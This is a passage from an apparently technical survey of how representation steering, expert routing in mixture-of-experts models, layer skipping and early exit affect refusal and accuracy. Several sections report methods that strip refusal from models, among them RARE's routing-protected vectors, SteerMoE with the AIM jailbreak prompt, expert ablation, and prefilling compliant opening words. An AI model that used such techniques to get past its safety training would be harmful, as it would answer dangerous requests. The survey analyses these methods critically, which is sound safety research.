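Most of the content interventions described earlier add a vector to the residual stream, which changes queries, keys, values and feed-forward inputs at once. Luo and colleagues do not settle this case. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, examined part of it by freezing one part of the model at a time during refusal steering. To freeze attention, at each step they ran the model without steering, recorded every attention weight, and inserted those weights into the steered run.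 They tested both inducing refusal of harmless requests and suppressing refusal of harmful ones in three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters.

| What they blocked | Average loss of steering effect |
|---|---|
| All changes to attention weights | 8.8% |
| All changes to the values that heads copy | 64.0% |
| The vector's direct effect on those values | 47.0% |
| The vector's direct effect on feed-forward blocks | 45.2% |

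Refusal steering thus works mainly by changing what attention heads copy and depends little on changing where they read. The largest loss from freezing attention was 15%, when suppressing refusal in Llama 3.2 3B. Cheng and colleagues tested only refusal, so vectors for other behaviours may depend more on changes in attention.

They also didn't measure capability. If a refusal vector keeps about nine-tenths of its effect with attention frozen, engineers could freeze attention and see whether scores on mathematics and long-document retrieval recover. A recovery would mean that the damage came from the attention shift, which contributes little to the vector's effect. If the scores stayed low, the altered content would be the likelier cause. Freezing attention takes an extra unsteered run at every step, which would roughly double the computation, but that matters little for a diagnostic test.

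Until someone runs such a test, a drop in capability after steering is weak evidence against editing representations, because part of the drop may come from accidentally changing the model's pathways. A fair comparison with attention boosting would adjust both methods to have the same effect on the target behaviour, then measure capability and the change in attention for each. In a mixture-of-experts model, it would also have to record which experts ran.

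## Do experts carry behaviour or subject matter?

In a mixture-of-experts model, a steering vector can also send tokens to different experts. How much this matters depends on what the experts do. Expert steering with SteerMoE assumes that some experts promote refusal and others compliance, so that an engineer can make a model safer by choosing between them. Experts might instead specialise by subject, with some used mostly for code and others for translation. Rerouting a dangerous request would then mainly send it to experts in the wrong subject, and the model could become less capable without becoming safer.

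### Changing the response but not the topic

*RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether routing changes more with a model's behaviour or with the topic. It compared the routers' probabilities using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and increases the more they differ.

They first gave models a harmful request followed by either a prewritten refusal or compliant answer, and compared the routing of the answer tokens. They also placed a fixed text that induces refusal before ordinary coding tasks and Cherokee–English translation tasks. Finally, they rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with similar wording. For example, a request for instructions on stealing someone's identity became one about getting a legal identity. The table shows the main results. The figures in its first two rows are from Qwen3-30B.

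| What changed | What stayed the same | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal or compliance | Harmful request | 0.014 |
| Harmful request | Refusal | 0.349 |
| Refusal-inducing text added | Coding or translation task | 0.010 and 0.035 |
| Coding or translation | Refusal-inducing text | 0.338 |
| Harmful or harmless aim | Topic and most of the wording | 0.101 |
| Topic | Harmful aim | 0.236 |

In every comparison, routing changed more with topic than with behaviour or intent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that routers respond mainly to the content of a request, and that engineers should steer the representations rather than the choice of experts.

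The results for coding and translation are weaker than they look, because the researchers measured routing before the model had begun to answer. They compared the routing of the task's own words, which were identical with and without the added text. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* finds that routing on a prompt doesn't predict routing during the response. In the later layers of GPT-OSS-20B, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon used the same experts while the model read them, and the routing diverged only as the model wrote its answer to the question.

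Comparing refusals with compliant answers avoids this problem because it uses the answer tokens, but some experts could still affect refusal. In Qwen3, the two kinds of answer shared an average of 7.18 of the eight most-used experts in each layer. The remaining 0.82 per layer adds up to about 39 experts across 48 layers, whereas SteerMoE's safety settings force on at most 20. In GPT-OSS-20B, the total difference is only about two experts, so fewer could affect refusal. Zhang and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out experts associated with behaviour.

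### Steering without changing the experts

They also argue that unintended changes in routing can make a steering vector less effective. Four existing steering methods had an average success rate of only 9.5% on Mixtral. The rate rose to 51.8% when they kept the experts the model would have chosen without steering.

RARE achieves this by removing the part of the vector that the router can detect. Let R be the router's matrix, and let the columns of Q be perpendicular unit vectors that span its rows. For a steering vector u, the edit is

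u′ = u − QQᵀu

h′ = h + u′

The corrected vector lies in the router's null space (Ru′ = 0), so the edit doesn't change the router's scores (Rh′ = Rh).

In the toy router described earlier, expert A's score was the first entry of h, expert B's was the second, and h was (2, 1, 0). Adding u = (−1.5, 1.5, 2) would change the scores from 2 and 1 to 0.5 and 2.5, so B would replace A. The projection reduces u to (0, 0, 2), so A still runs but receives (2, 1, 2). Mixtral's routers have eight rows, so the projection removes at most eight of a steering vector's 4,096 dimensions at each layer.

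The edit can still affect later routers, so RARE also runs the model without steering and stores the vector h₀ that each router receives. At selected later layers it corrects the steered vector h′ to

h₀ + (I − QQᵀ)(h′ − h₀)

The corrections restore the part the router can detect and keep the rest of the edit. On Mixtral, they made most later routers' scores almost identical to those from the unsteered run.

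In a test of removing refusal from six models, the same vector made them answer 14.6% of harmful requests without the routing protection and 53.3% with it. The rate rose in all six models. The size of the gain is less certain because the researchers seem to have tuned the vector's strength with the protection on, and a different strength might have worked better without it.

These results also support the view that routing influences behaviour, since restoring it increased the success rate so much. But this doesn't mean that particular experts specialise in refusal. A vector computed from the model's ordinary activations may just work badly when unfamiliar experts process it.

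The truthfulness results are closer to a safety application. RARE raised average accuracy on TruthfulQA from 41.0% to 58.6%, while a standard steering method without routing protection reached 42.2%. The test measured only which of several given answers the model rated most likely, so it doesn't show that the model would write more truthful text. The experiment also didn't compare the same vector with and without routing protection. RARE reached only 46.5% with a plain difference-in-means vector, so much of the gain comes from how the vector is computed.

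Keeping the same experts did not make edits precise, either. Using RARE to replace individual facts raised the success rate from 16.8% to 96.3%, but it reduced the share of related facts that the model still preferred from 85.0% to 22.9%.

### RARE compared with SteerMoE

Zhang and colleagues also compared RARE with SteerMoE. The table shows percentages averaged over six models. RepE is the standard steering method from the truthfulness test.

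| Method | Harmful requests answered | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | 77.8 |
| RepE | 18.7 | 65.7 |
| SteerMoE with a jailbreak prompt | 46.3 | 64.5 |
| RARE | 53.3 | 67.8 |

RARE had a larger effect and preserved slightly more capability. But the test used both methods to remove refusal, so it doesn't show which would be better at making a model safer. A method that works in one direction may not work as well in the other. In Fayyaz and colleagues' own tests, SteerMoE lowered Mixtral's safety much more than it raised it.

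RARE's lead also depends on how the researchers computed its vector. They tried five methods, all with the same routing protection. With a plain difference-in-means vector, the models answered only 21.5% of harmful requests, less than half of SteerMoE's figure. Three other methods reached 19.6% to 38.0%. Only the version that also adjusts for how activations vary within each group of examples beat SteerMoE. The comparison therefore doesn't show that editing representations generally works better than choosing experts.

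SteerMoE's figure is also hard to interpret, because Zhang and colleagues combined the method with the AIM jailbreak prompt and don't report results for AIM alone. In Fayyaz and colleagues' tests, AIM usually worked on Qwen3 without steering, so the prompt may account for much of SteerMoE's effect here.

The effects also varied by model, which the averages don't show. RARE had a much larger effect than SteerMoE on DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3, SteerMoE had the larger effect on Phi-mini and GPT-OSS-20B, and the two were nearly equal on Mixtral. The two methods' MMLU scores differ by 3.3 points on a sample of 228 questions, or about eight questions per model. Both methods lost at least 10 points compared with the unedited models, whereas Arditi and colleagues removed refusal from dense models with almost no loss.

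### How much refusal signal is in one expert?

*Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* is hard to reconcile with RARE's claim that steering needs routing protection. The paper describes suppressing refusal in GPT-OSS-20B, Mixtral and OLMoE with a plain difference-in-means vector, without protecting the routing. The models answered between 66% and 94% of harmful requests, depending on the model and the system prompt, and Mixtral answered at least 77%.

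Some of the disagreement comes from measurement. With no system prompt, unedited Mixtral already answered 46% of the harmful requests in this study, but only 12% in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The studies used different judges and only partly overlapping test prompts. But with safety instructions in the system prompt, unedited Mixtral answered only 6 to 8% in this study, and the vector still raised this to 77%. The studies also computed and applied their vectors differently, so routing protection may help some vectors a great deal and be unnecessary for others.

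The researchers then tested whether the refusal signal came from particular experts. They ran every expert on harmful and harmless prompts, computed a difference-in-means vector from each one's output, and subtracted one of these vectors from the stream instead of the full vector. When they searched across layers, the best single-expert vector recovered 78% of the full vector's effect on average. At the layer where the full vector worked best, a single-expert vector recovered 54%.

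These percentages are somewhat too high because they don't subtract the requests that the unedited models answered anyway. Without a system prompt, OLMoE answered 64% of the requests unedited and 90% after full steering, so by the study's measure, doing nothing would count as recovering 71% of the effect. Subtracting the unedited rates lowers the two averages to roughly 73% and 45%. After this subtraction, the fixed-layer edit has no effect on Mixtral with any of the system prompts.

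Even the higher figure shows only that one expert's output can contain much of the information needed to steer refusal, and that expert may have passed on a signal already in its input. It doesn't show that an engineer can control refusal by choosing one expert, because the edit is a content intervention that subtracts a direction from the residual stream and leaves the router unchanged.

Routing statistics mostly failed to identify the useful experts. The researchers counted how often each expert ranked first on harmful and on harmless requests, using the last five tokens of each prompt. They then compared the vectors of experts whose counts differed greatly with those of other experts chosen at random. The table shows the average share of harmful requests that the model answered in short trials.

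| Model and system prompt | Experts chosen by routing | Random experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, none | 32% | 12% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, short safety instruction | 20% | 10% |
| Mixtral, none | 25% | 23% |
| Mixtral, short safety instruction | 4% | 21% |
| OLMoE, none | 27% | 28% |
| OLMoE, short safety instruction | 33% | 27% |

The statistics helped reliably only in GPT-OSS-20B. In Mixtral, random experts did better when the system prompt included a safety instruction.

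This is a problem for the idea that experts used more often on harmful prompts are responsible for refusal. It is weaker evidence against SteerMoE, which counts every selected expert over the response tokens. Counting only the top-ranked expert discards a lot of information. In GPT-OSS-20B, the top expert's weight is only about 1.1 times that of the fourth, so a very small change can alter which one ranks first. The study also tested where to find steering vectors, and an expert that is a poor source of them could still be worth switching on or off.

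### Forcing a format or a topic

Athmaram and colleagues changed the routing and found that the result depended on the kind of behaviour. They tested format with the colon, which introduces a type in Python code but separates hours from minutes in a clock time. They recorded which experts Qwen3 used most often for colons in clock times, then routed colons in Python code through those experts. Digits rose from 8.7% to 79.2% of the characters the model wrote, compared with 1.8% when the colons were routed along a random path.

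They also built a path from Chinese words about religion, which raised the probability of English religious words to 7.1 times the level on a random path. Since the Chinese and English words share no tokens, the path must have carried some of their meaning rather than just repeating the words used to build it. But the probability rose only from 0.12% to 0.83%, and the generated text hardly changed. The money path described earlier had the same limitation. Of nine topics, only religion and money responded strongly, and law responded weakly.

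The researchers think formats affect the text more because they reinforce themselves. Once a model has written one digit, another becomes more likely. Forcing the path for only the first generated token raised the share of digits to 21%, and forcing it for the first four raised it to 60%. A religious word probably raises the chance of further religious words less than a digit raises the chance of further digits.

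Refusal may behave more like a format than a topic. A model that begins with "I'm sorry, but I can't" will usually finish the refusal, and Coalson and Hong could undo much of a model's safety training by writing the first few words of a compliant answer. Expert steering might therefore work by changing the opening words rather than the model's judgement of harm. This would also explain why the token "Sorry" activates most of SteerMoE's safety experts in Qwen3. But Athmaram and colleagues didn't test refusal, and the explanation doesn't fit every method. Te Lintelo and colleagues' routing mask acts only while the model reads the prompt, yet it often led to relevant answers instead of stock refusals.

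The experiment with forced paths shows what an expert can make a model do, but not what the model normally uses it for. To test normal use, Athmaram and colleagues removed one expert from the path the model had selected on its own, and compared the effect with that of removing a similar expert outside that path. They found no reliable difference in the probability of the expected words. Other experts may have compensated, or the removed expert may not have mattered much.

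The effects also varied between models. The religion path raised the probability of religious words to only 1.3 times the random-path level in OLMoE, and lowered it to 0.2 times that level in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Format steering initially failed in OLMoE because the forced expert greatly increased the total weight of the experts' output. When the researchers kept this total at its normal level, the share of digits rose from 4% to 28%. A null result in a new model can therefore be caused by how the intervention changes the weights.

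### Switching off five experts in Mixtral

In *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, Siddiky (2026) compared routing on ten harmless and ten harmful prompts. Of Mixtral's 256 experts, 216 ran about equally often on both, 22 clearly favoured harmless prompts and 18 clearly favoured harmful ones. Switching off the five experts that most favoured harmless prompts reduced refusals on 100 harmful prompts from 24 to 14, counting other replies that gave no meaningful help as refusals.

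After the edit, eighteen refusals became harmful answers and eight harmful answers became refusals. If the edit made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

A second experiment selected five experts by how strongly their routing weights affected the model's prediction error. Switching them off reduced refusals from 34 to 22: 15 responses changed from refusal to compliance, and three changed from compliance to refusal. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

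This gives some evidence that routing affects refusal, but the unedited model refused 24 prompts in one experiment and 34 in the other, a gap as large as the first effect. Siddiky also doesn't report switching off five random experts, so switching off any five might weaken refusal about as much. It is also unclear why experts used more on harmless prompts should support refusal. Perhaps they do general work that the model needs to recognise or decline a request.

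### Experts that follow the steps of reasoning

Better evidence that experts can carry behaviour comes from reasoning models. A model solving one mathematics problem may plan, calculate and check its work, so its behaviour changes while the topic stays the same. *Routes of Reasoning* (Wang, Fayyaz and Peng, 2026), which shares two authors with SteerMoE, studied whether routing follows these changes.

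They had GPT-5.5 label each segment of Qwen3's reasoning with one of six roles, such as planning, carrying out a step or reflecting on earlier work. They then trained a probe to predict the role from the router scores. With scores from nine layers, the probe reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.659, compared with 0.658 for a probe on the full residual stream at its best layer. Always guessing the most common role scored 0.096. The probes didn't depend only on telltale openings such as "Wait", since a version that read whole segments still worked well without the first five tokens.

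The associations also held across subjects. The researchers compared datasets covering mathematics, code, science and general knowledge, and measured how much more often each expert ran during a given role. At the layer with the clearest pattern, profiles for the same role in different datasets had an average correlation of 0.73, compared with −0.11 for different roles. Six of the ten experts most associated with planning were the same in all six datasets.

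These results are consistent with RARE's measurements, because a sentence that proposes a plan usually differs in wording and content from one that carries out a calculation, and the router may respond to those differences. But the results show that the content a router responds to can include a sentence's function as well as its subject.

Wang, Fayyaz and Peng then switched off the experts associated with planning. Across four models and four benchmarks, this shortened the generated text by a median of 30.4%, and accuracy never fell by more than half a percentage point. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen experts made the text longer in 14 of the 16 cases.

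In their clearest test, they took 314 points where Qwen3.6 had already found an answer and was about to start another stage of reasoning. From each point, they generated the continuation twice with the same random seed, once normally and once with the planning experts switched off. In the normal runs, the first new plan opened another line of enquiry 23 times and moved to finish 23 times. With the planning experts off, those counts were 11 and 68. Since the problem and the earlier text were identical, the change in routing must have caused the difference.

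The labels still didn't reliably predict what an expert would do. Switching off the experts associated with reflection made Qwen3 express fewer doubts, but it kept checking its answer and wrote 5% more text. Switching off the planning experts changed what the model planned to do next but didn't stop it from planning. Wang and colleagues caution that an association between an expert and a behaviour doesn't establish what that expert controls. They didn't test refusal, so the study shows that routing can affect behaviour, but not that it can make a model safer.

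### Most experts do several jobs

An expert may specialise in neither behaviour nor subject matter. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find, for each expert, the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select it. They sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert covered one subject, all its features should fall into one group, while random assignment would spread them over about 17. On average, an expert's features fell into 11.3 groups in the GPT-OSS-20B layer they examined and 10.8 in the OLMoE layer. Experts were slightly more focused than chance would produce, but most handled many unrelated kinds of text.

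Such an expert can still help with a particular subject. Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, ranked experts by how often they ran on mathematics questions and how strongly they favoured the most important tokens. Giving the top-ranked expert more weight improved all ten tested models' scores on a set of mathematics questions. An expert that helps with mathematics may also process unrelated text, so the improvement doesn't show that it specialises in mathematics.

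Sequences of experts seem to have more consistent meanings than single experts. Ye and colleagues grouped tokens that used the same top-ranked experts through nine middle layers of GPT-OSS-20B. One group contained the English word "overseas" and two Chinese words with similar meanings. They also found that in the middle layers, the part of the stream that affects routing contains little information about language or the exact token. Routing there seems to follow what a token does in its context, which can include both its subject and its role in the sentence.

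An edit to one expert affects every kind of text the model routes to it. Forcing an expert on to encourage refusal may also disrupt mathematics or translation, even if the edit works on harmful requests. Engineers could limit the damage by making the change small or applying it only to suspicious prompts. They would also need to test it on ordinary tasks, because they can infer little about the expert's other uses from its association with refusal.

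### How both findings could be true

RARE measures how routing normally changes when a model's response changes, whereas SteerMoE and the reasoning experiments change the routing and observe the effect on the response. The results can differ because a model may use nearly the same experts for refusals and compliant answers, yet still move toward refusal when an engineer forces a few experts to run. This could happen because the forced experts receive much more weight than usual or change the first few words of the response.

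Ordinary routing can affect safety too. When Liang and colleagues gave a safety-trained OLMoE the routing it had before safety training, the model lost much of its protection against jailbreaks, although it still responded safely to more than half the prompts. That model's safety training had changed its routing, so routing may matter less in other models.

A more decisive experiment would start with a vector that makes a model refuse jailbreaks it would otherwise answer. Researchers could record which experts run with and without the vector, then swap those selections between the two runs. If the steered run's experts produced refusals without the vector, routing would carry the behaviour. If the vector still produced refusals with the original experts, the change in content would be enough without a change in routing. Zhang and colleagues ran a version of the second test on Mixtral, but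 they measured the removal of refusal, not its addition.

Until researchers run both tests for adding refusal, the evidence supports using routing to influence some behaviours, but not treating the selected experts as the source of a model's refusals. SteerMoE's small safety gains are consistent with this. An engineer who uses expert steering as a defence should compare the chosen experts with random ones given the same weight, and check whether the model still refuses when an attacker supplies the first words of its answer. An engineer who uses a steering vector should repeat the test with the original routing, since the vector may unintentionally change which experts are selected, and this may cause part of any failure.

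## Skipped layers, early exits and when to stop reasoning

Expert steering changes which networks process a token, but the token still passes through every layer. Engineers can also change how many layers run, or how much a model writes before it answers. They usually do this to save computation, so most of the safety evidence is about side effects.

### A short history of adaptive depth

Alex Graves proposed adaptive computation time in 2016 for recurrent networks, which apply the same layer repeatedly. After each step, a small unit outputs a halting score, and the network moves on to the next input once the scores add up to nearly one, so hard inputs get more steps. In 2022, Schuster and colleagues applied a similar idea to transformers with CALM (Confident Adaptive Language Modeling), an early-exit method that skips the remaining layers once the model's confidence is high enough.

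Mixture-of-Depths, which Raposo and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses layer skipping instead. A router scores the tokens, sends the highest-scoring ones through the layer and lets the others bypass it. Newer methods such as FlexiDepth and DiffSkip (both 2025) add routers to pretrained models.

Researchers normally judge these methods by whether the faster model stays accurate. CALM, for example, limits how far its early answers may differ on average from those of the full model. A model could pass such a test and still stop refusing some harmful requests, especially if the test data contain few such requests.

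### What skipping does to refusal

In *SafeDepth*, Nizhang Li and Ian Harris compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with two versions of it that skip computation. FlexiDepth can skip whole layers in the second half of the model, and DiffSkip can skip feed-forward blocks. On adversarial requests from WildJailbreak, the full model gave harmful answers 8.33% of the time, FlexiDepth 41.67% and DiffSkip 31.25%.

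Ordinary benchmarks showed little sign of this. FlexiDepth scored 65.5% on MMLU, compared with 67.0% for the full model. FlexiDepth and DiffSkip both refused 12% of the harmless XSTest prompts, up from 4.4%, so they had not simply become more compliant. DiffSkip's results are hard to interpret because it got stuck repeating itself in 92% of its WildJailbreak responses, compared with 4% for FlexiDepth.

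To find out when skipping causes the damage, Li and Harris restored the skipped layers while FlexiDepth processed the prompt, while it generated the answer, or during both. The table shows percentages.

| Phase with all layers running | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Refusals of harmless prompts, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 41.67 | 11.9 | 12.0 |
| Reading | 9.6 | 5.0 | 27.6 |
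| Writing | 36.4 | 13.2 | 4.8 |
| Both | 7.6 | 5.0 | 7.2 |

With every layer running, FlexiDepth was about as safe as the original Llama, which is good evidence that skipping caused the extra harmful answers. Running every layer only in the reading phase restored most of the protection, but it more than doubled refusals of harmless prompts. The exact size of the WildJailbreak drop is uncertain because the rows may cover different prompts. The last three figures in that column fit a test of 250 prompts, while 41.67% fits 96 and can't be a share of 250.

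The researchers also restored single layers during reading. Restoring either layer 18 or layer 20 cut harmful answers from 50% to 21.9%. Restoring layer 23 cut them only to 46.9%, layer 32 had no effect, and some layers made the model less safe. Restoring layer 18 only during writing also had no effect. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 32 prompts, in which the largest drop would be nine answers, so the ranking of layers is rough. Still, each test added one layer of computation and the results differed widely, so safety depends on which layers run as well as how many.

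### One layer can reverse an answer

The same study adds to the evidence that a model can represent harm without refusing. A probe at layer 16 ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones 94.6% of the time. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the probe at layer 20 classified the prompt as dangerous, but the model still gave a harmful answer.

Li and Harris then changed one decision, whether to run or skip a single later layer, while the model read the prompt. One prompt asked for a fake news report about a government disaster. The model refused when it ran layer 21 and wrote the report when it skipped that layer. For another prompt, running layer 20 instead of skipping it turned a harmful answer into a refusal.

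Such reversals were rare. Among the combinations of prompt and layer on which two automatic judges agreed, skipping the layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer in six and left the refusal in place in 170. Running a skipped layer produced one new refusal. A single layer can therefore determine the answer after the harm is readable, but it usually doesn't. The 62 cases show that the information was present at layer 20, but not that a different choice of layers would have made the model use it.

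### The router, the adapter and the search

SafeDepth, the method, tries to learn which layers a model can skip without becoming unsafe. The original Llama stays frozen. For each token at each of the 32 layers, a small router computes one score for running the layer and one for skipping it:

scores = W₂ σ(W₁h + e_layer + e_phase) + b

Here h is the token's rescaled stream vector and σ is a non-linear function. The two e terms are learned vectors that identify the layer and the phase (reading or writing). The layer runs if its "run" score is higher.

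Skipping a layer causes two problems. The next layer receives a vector without the usual addition, and later tokens can't attend to the skipped token at that layer because it has no key or value there. SafeDepth still computes the key and value, and it replaces the rest of the layer with a skip adapter, a much smaller network that learns to imitate the layer's output:

h_next = h + W_up σ(W_down h)

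The model needs both the adapters and the keys and values. Its GSM8K accuracy was 66.6% with both, 4.0% without the adapters and 0.8% without the keys and values. The adapter also makes this a mixed intervention, because it writes new content to the stream in place of the layer's usual output.

In the first stage of training, the router and adapters learn to predict text much as the full model does while running fewer layers. Nothing at this stage indicates which routes are safe. A judge can label a finished answer as harmful, but the label doesn't identify which of the many routing decisions was responsible. The second stage therefore searches for it:

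1. The model answers a request. If the answer is harmful, the search changes the decisions at one layer for all the prompt's tokens and generates the answer again.
2. If this makes the answer safe, the search restores the original route and changes one token at a time at that layer.
3. A change counts as successful only if the new answer is safe, complete and coherent. If no single change works, the search tries small combinations and keeps a successful one as a group.
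4. The router trains on the results. The model then answers again and the search repeats, because a new route changes the vectors that later routing decisions depend on.

The search tests changes in both directions, from skip to run and from run to skip. If S is the router's score for a change, the training loss for one request is

loss = −ln(Σ exp(S) over successful changes / Σ exp(S) over all tested changes)

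Suppose the search tested three changes with scores of 1, 0 and 0, and only the first made the answer safe. After a softmax, the first change has 58% of the total, so the loss is 0.55. Raising its score to 3 gives it 91% and lowers the loss to 0.09. Another term preserves routes that already produce good answers, including answers to harmless requests, which makes the router less likely to learn to make the model refuse everything. The finished system can run without the search or the judge.

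### Gains and remaining gaps

The table compares SafeDepth with the full model and FlexiDepth. All figures are percentages except those in the last two rows, which give the computation per response in trillions of operations.

| Measure | Full model | FlexiDepth | SafeDepth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | 8.33 | 41.67 | 30.21 |
| Harmful answers, HarmBench | 3.77 | 11.95 | 5.72 |
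| Harmful answers, human-written jailbreaks | 9.00 | 55.44 | 25.25 |
| Refusals of harmless WildJailbreak requests | 21.88 | 5.47 | 8.59 |
| Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts | 4.40 | 12.00 | 4.00 |
| MMLU score | 66.95 | 65.52 | 58.79 |
| GSM8K score | 70.36 | 65.66 | 66.64 |
| Computation, WildJailbreak | 3.97 | 7.07 | 5.34 |
| Computation, GSM8K | 3.70 | 3.19 | 2.60 |

SafeDepth gave fewer harmful answers than FlexiDepth on all five tests of harmful requests, three of which appear here. But on WildJailbreak it gave 3.6 times as many harmful answers as the full model, even though its safety training used examples from the same dataset. The full model's greater caution may explain some of this gap, since it refused 21.88% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, but on XSTest it refused harmless prompts at about the same rate as SafeDepth.

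SafeDepth also scored 8 points lower than the full model on MMLU. It used 30% less computation than the full model on school mathematics but 35% more on WildJailbreak, where its responses were twice as long on average. Refusals are short, so a model that complies more often also writes more.

The rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak was 46.8% before the safety search and 30.21% after it, which suggests that the search helped considerably. The size of the improvement is approximate, because the first figure is consistent with a sample of 250 prompts and the second with a sample of 96. A simpler option, running every layer while FlexiDepth processed the prompt, gave only 9.6% harmful answers but many more refusals of harmless prompts.

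In two published examples, SafeDepth refused requests that the full model answered, so running only selected layers can sometimes be safer than running all of them. But on average SafeDepth was less safe than the full model, so it is better evidence that engineers can repair some of the damage from skipping layers than that skipping can make an undamaged model safer.

### Exiting before misleading context takes hold

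Later layers can also make a model less accurate. Halawi and colleagues (2024) showed that when a prompt contains wrongly labelled examples, accuracy can peak at an intermediate layer and then fall. Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues used early exit to limit this damage in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2026, first posted in 2025).

The method allows exits only in the second half of the model because earlier layers often give wrong answers a high probability. At each layer in that half, it computes a probability for every possible answer. The model gives the most probable answer at the first of these layers where its probability reaches a threshold λ. If no layer reaches λ, the model discards the context and answers from the question alone. With λ = 0.8, for example, a model that gives "positive" a probability of 0.65 at layer 18 and 0.83 at layer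 21 answers "positive" at layer 21, before the remaining layers can move it toward a wrong label in the examples.

To choose λ, the researchers count an error as 1 and a correct answer as 0, and compare the two ways of answering:

loss = (error with context and early exit) − (error without context)

The loss is 1 if the context makes a correct answer wrong, −1 if it makes a wrong answer correct, and 0 otherwise. A statistical procedure called Learn then Test uses calibration questions to select λ so that, with high probability, the average loss on new questions of the same kind is at most a chosen limit ε.

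The procedure requires losses between 0 and 1. Earlier work set negative losses to zero, which ignores the benefit of good context. Wynn and colleagues instead rescale the loss to (loss + 1)/2 and rescale the limit the same way. Suppose the context makes 10 out of 100 answers wrong and corrects 20 others. The average loss is −0.10, which meets a limit of 0.05. With negative losses set to zero, the average is 0.10, which exceeds the limit, so the threshold fails.

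The example also shows that the guarantee is weak. The threshold passes even though the context spoiled 10 answers, because good context elsewhere made up for them. The guarantee doesn't cover misleading prompts as a separate group. It also assumes that future prompts resemble the calibration data, which is false if an attacker sends only misleading prompts. The researchers acknowledge that the method gives no strong guarantee for worst-case prompts.

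They tested eight classification tasks on four Llama models, and question answering on T5-Large. Measured risk stayed within the limit on every task. With ε at 0.05, the classification models ran 53% fewer layers on average than with the earlier treatment of negative losses, though the reduction relative to the full model may differ. In question answering, the model discarded 3.0% of misleading passages and 0.9% of helpful ones. When it discarded a misleading passage, its answer without the passage was better than the early-exit answer 71% of the time. But it kept the other 97% of misleading passages, and only the early exit could have protected those answers.

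These tests measured wrong answers and did not include harmful requests. Li and Harris found that layers 18, 20 and 21 can affect whether Llama-3 refuses, and an exit at layer 16 would skip all three. The same exit could therefore protect a model from bad examples but also weaken its refusals.

### When to stop written reasoning

A reasoning model can also stop too late, after it has found the right answer and then abandoned it. *EAT* (Wang, McInerney and colleagues, 2025) describes a stopping rule that takes fairly little compute. After each paragraph, the rule temporarily adds the marker that ends the reasoning and measures the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. It ends the reasoning once the entropy has settled, although a settled prediction can still be wrong. On two sets of competition mathematics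 problems, the rule used 12 to 22% fewer tokens without lowering accuracy.

Other methods use a probe that predicts whether the model's final answer will be correct. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, show why even a perfect probe of this kind can't determine when to stop. They distinguish the commitment, the chance that the answer the model would give now is correct, from the verdict, the chance that its eventual answer will be correct. Stopping improves accuracy only when the commitment is higher than the verdict.

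| Chain of reasoning | Correct if stopped now | Correct if continued | Effect of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 50% | Gains 25 points |
| B | 25% | 50% | Loses 25 points |

The probe would report 50% for both chains, although the right decision for one is wrong for the other.

Zhou and colleagues then measured how often a model loses a correct answer. They let a 1.5-billion-parameter model continue four times from each of 379 places where it already had the correct answer. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average, and at 348 of those places the model never lost the answer. A perfect stopping rule, which knew the correct answers, would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points in this model and 2.5 in a 7-billion-parameter one, while using 39% fewer tokens. None of the practical rules they tested raised accuracy while using fewer tokens.

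In one of their experiments, which may have a lesson for security, they inserted a sentence into the reasoning at 90 of these points, claiming that an earlier step was mistaken and giving a wrong answer. The model was correct only 32.2% of the time if it had to answer immediately, but 93.6% of the time if it continued reasoning, almost the same as without the false hint. A rule that stopped the reasoning just after the hint would have preserved errors that the model usually corrected when it continued. Recovery may be less likely when the planted text concerns harm, as Reblitz-Richardson's experiment with GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning suggests.

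A broader comparison suggests that stopping rules have more room to improve accuracy. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of six models at many points and sampled 16 answers at each point. They then used the correct answers to calculate the best possible result for three strategies. Full reasoning scored 72.3%.

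| Strategy | What it sets | Tokens allowed to match full reasoning | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic routing | Full reasoning or none, for each question | 71.4% | About 73% |
| Fixed budget | A token limit for each question | 35.0% | About 76% |
| Dynamic early exit | A stopping point for each chain | 14.2% | About 81% |

More flexible strategies do better here by construction, because each can make any choice that the next less flexible one can. The three published methods the researchers tested fell short of these ceilings.

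In Guan and colleagues' study, full reasoning scored on average 9.0 points below the best stopping point in each chain, a much larger loss than Zhou and colleagues found. The choice of task explains some of the difference, since the gap was 1.8 points on MATH500, which both studies used, and 17.0 on difficult multiple-choice science questions. The method of measurement may explain more, because Guan and colleagues choose the highest measured accuracy in each chain, so chance could inflate their gap. If a model had a constant 50% chance of being right at 33 stopping points, the highest measured accuracy would typically be about 75%, and the model would appear to get much worse by the end.

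All these comparisons measure accuracy and token counts, not refusals. The term "harmful overthinking" can also mislead, because "harmful" in *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) means losing a correct answer. *Thinking Past the Answer* reports that stopping once the answer had stayed the same for five steps raised the rate of harmful overthinking in its tests from 10.1% to 18.4%.

### Does more reasoning change refusals?

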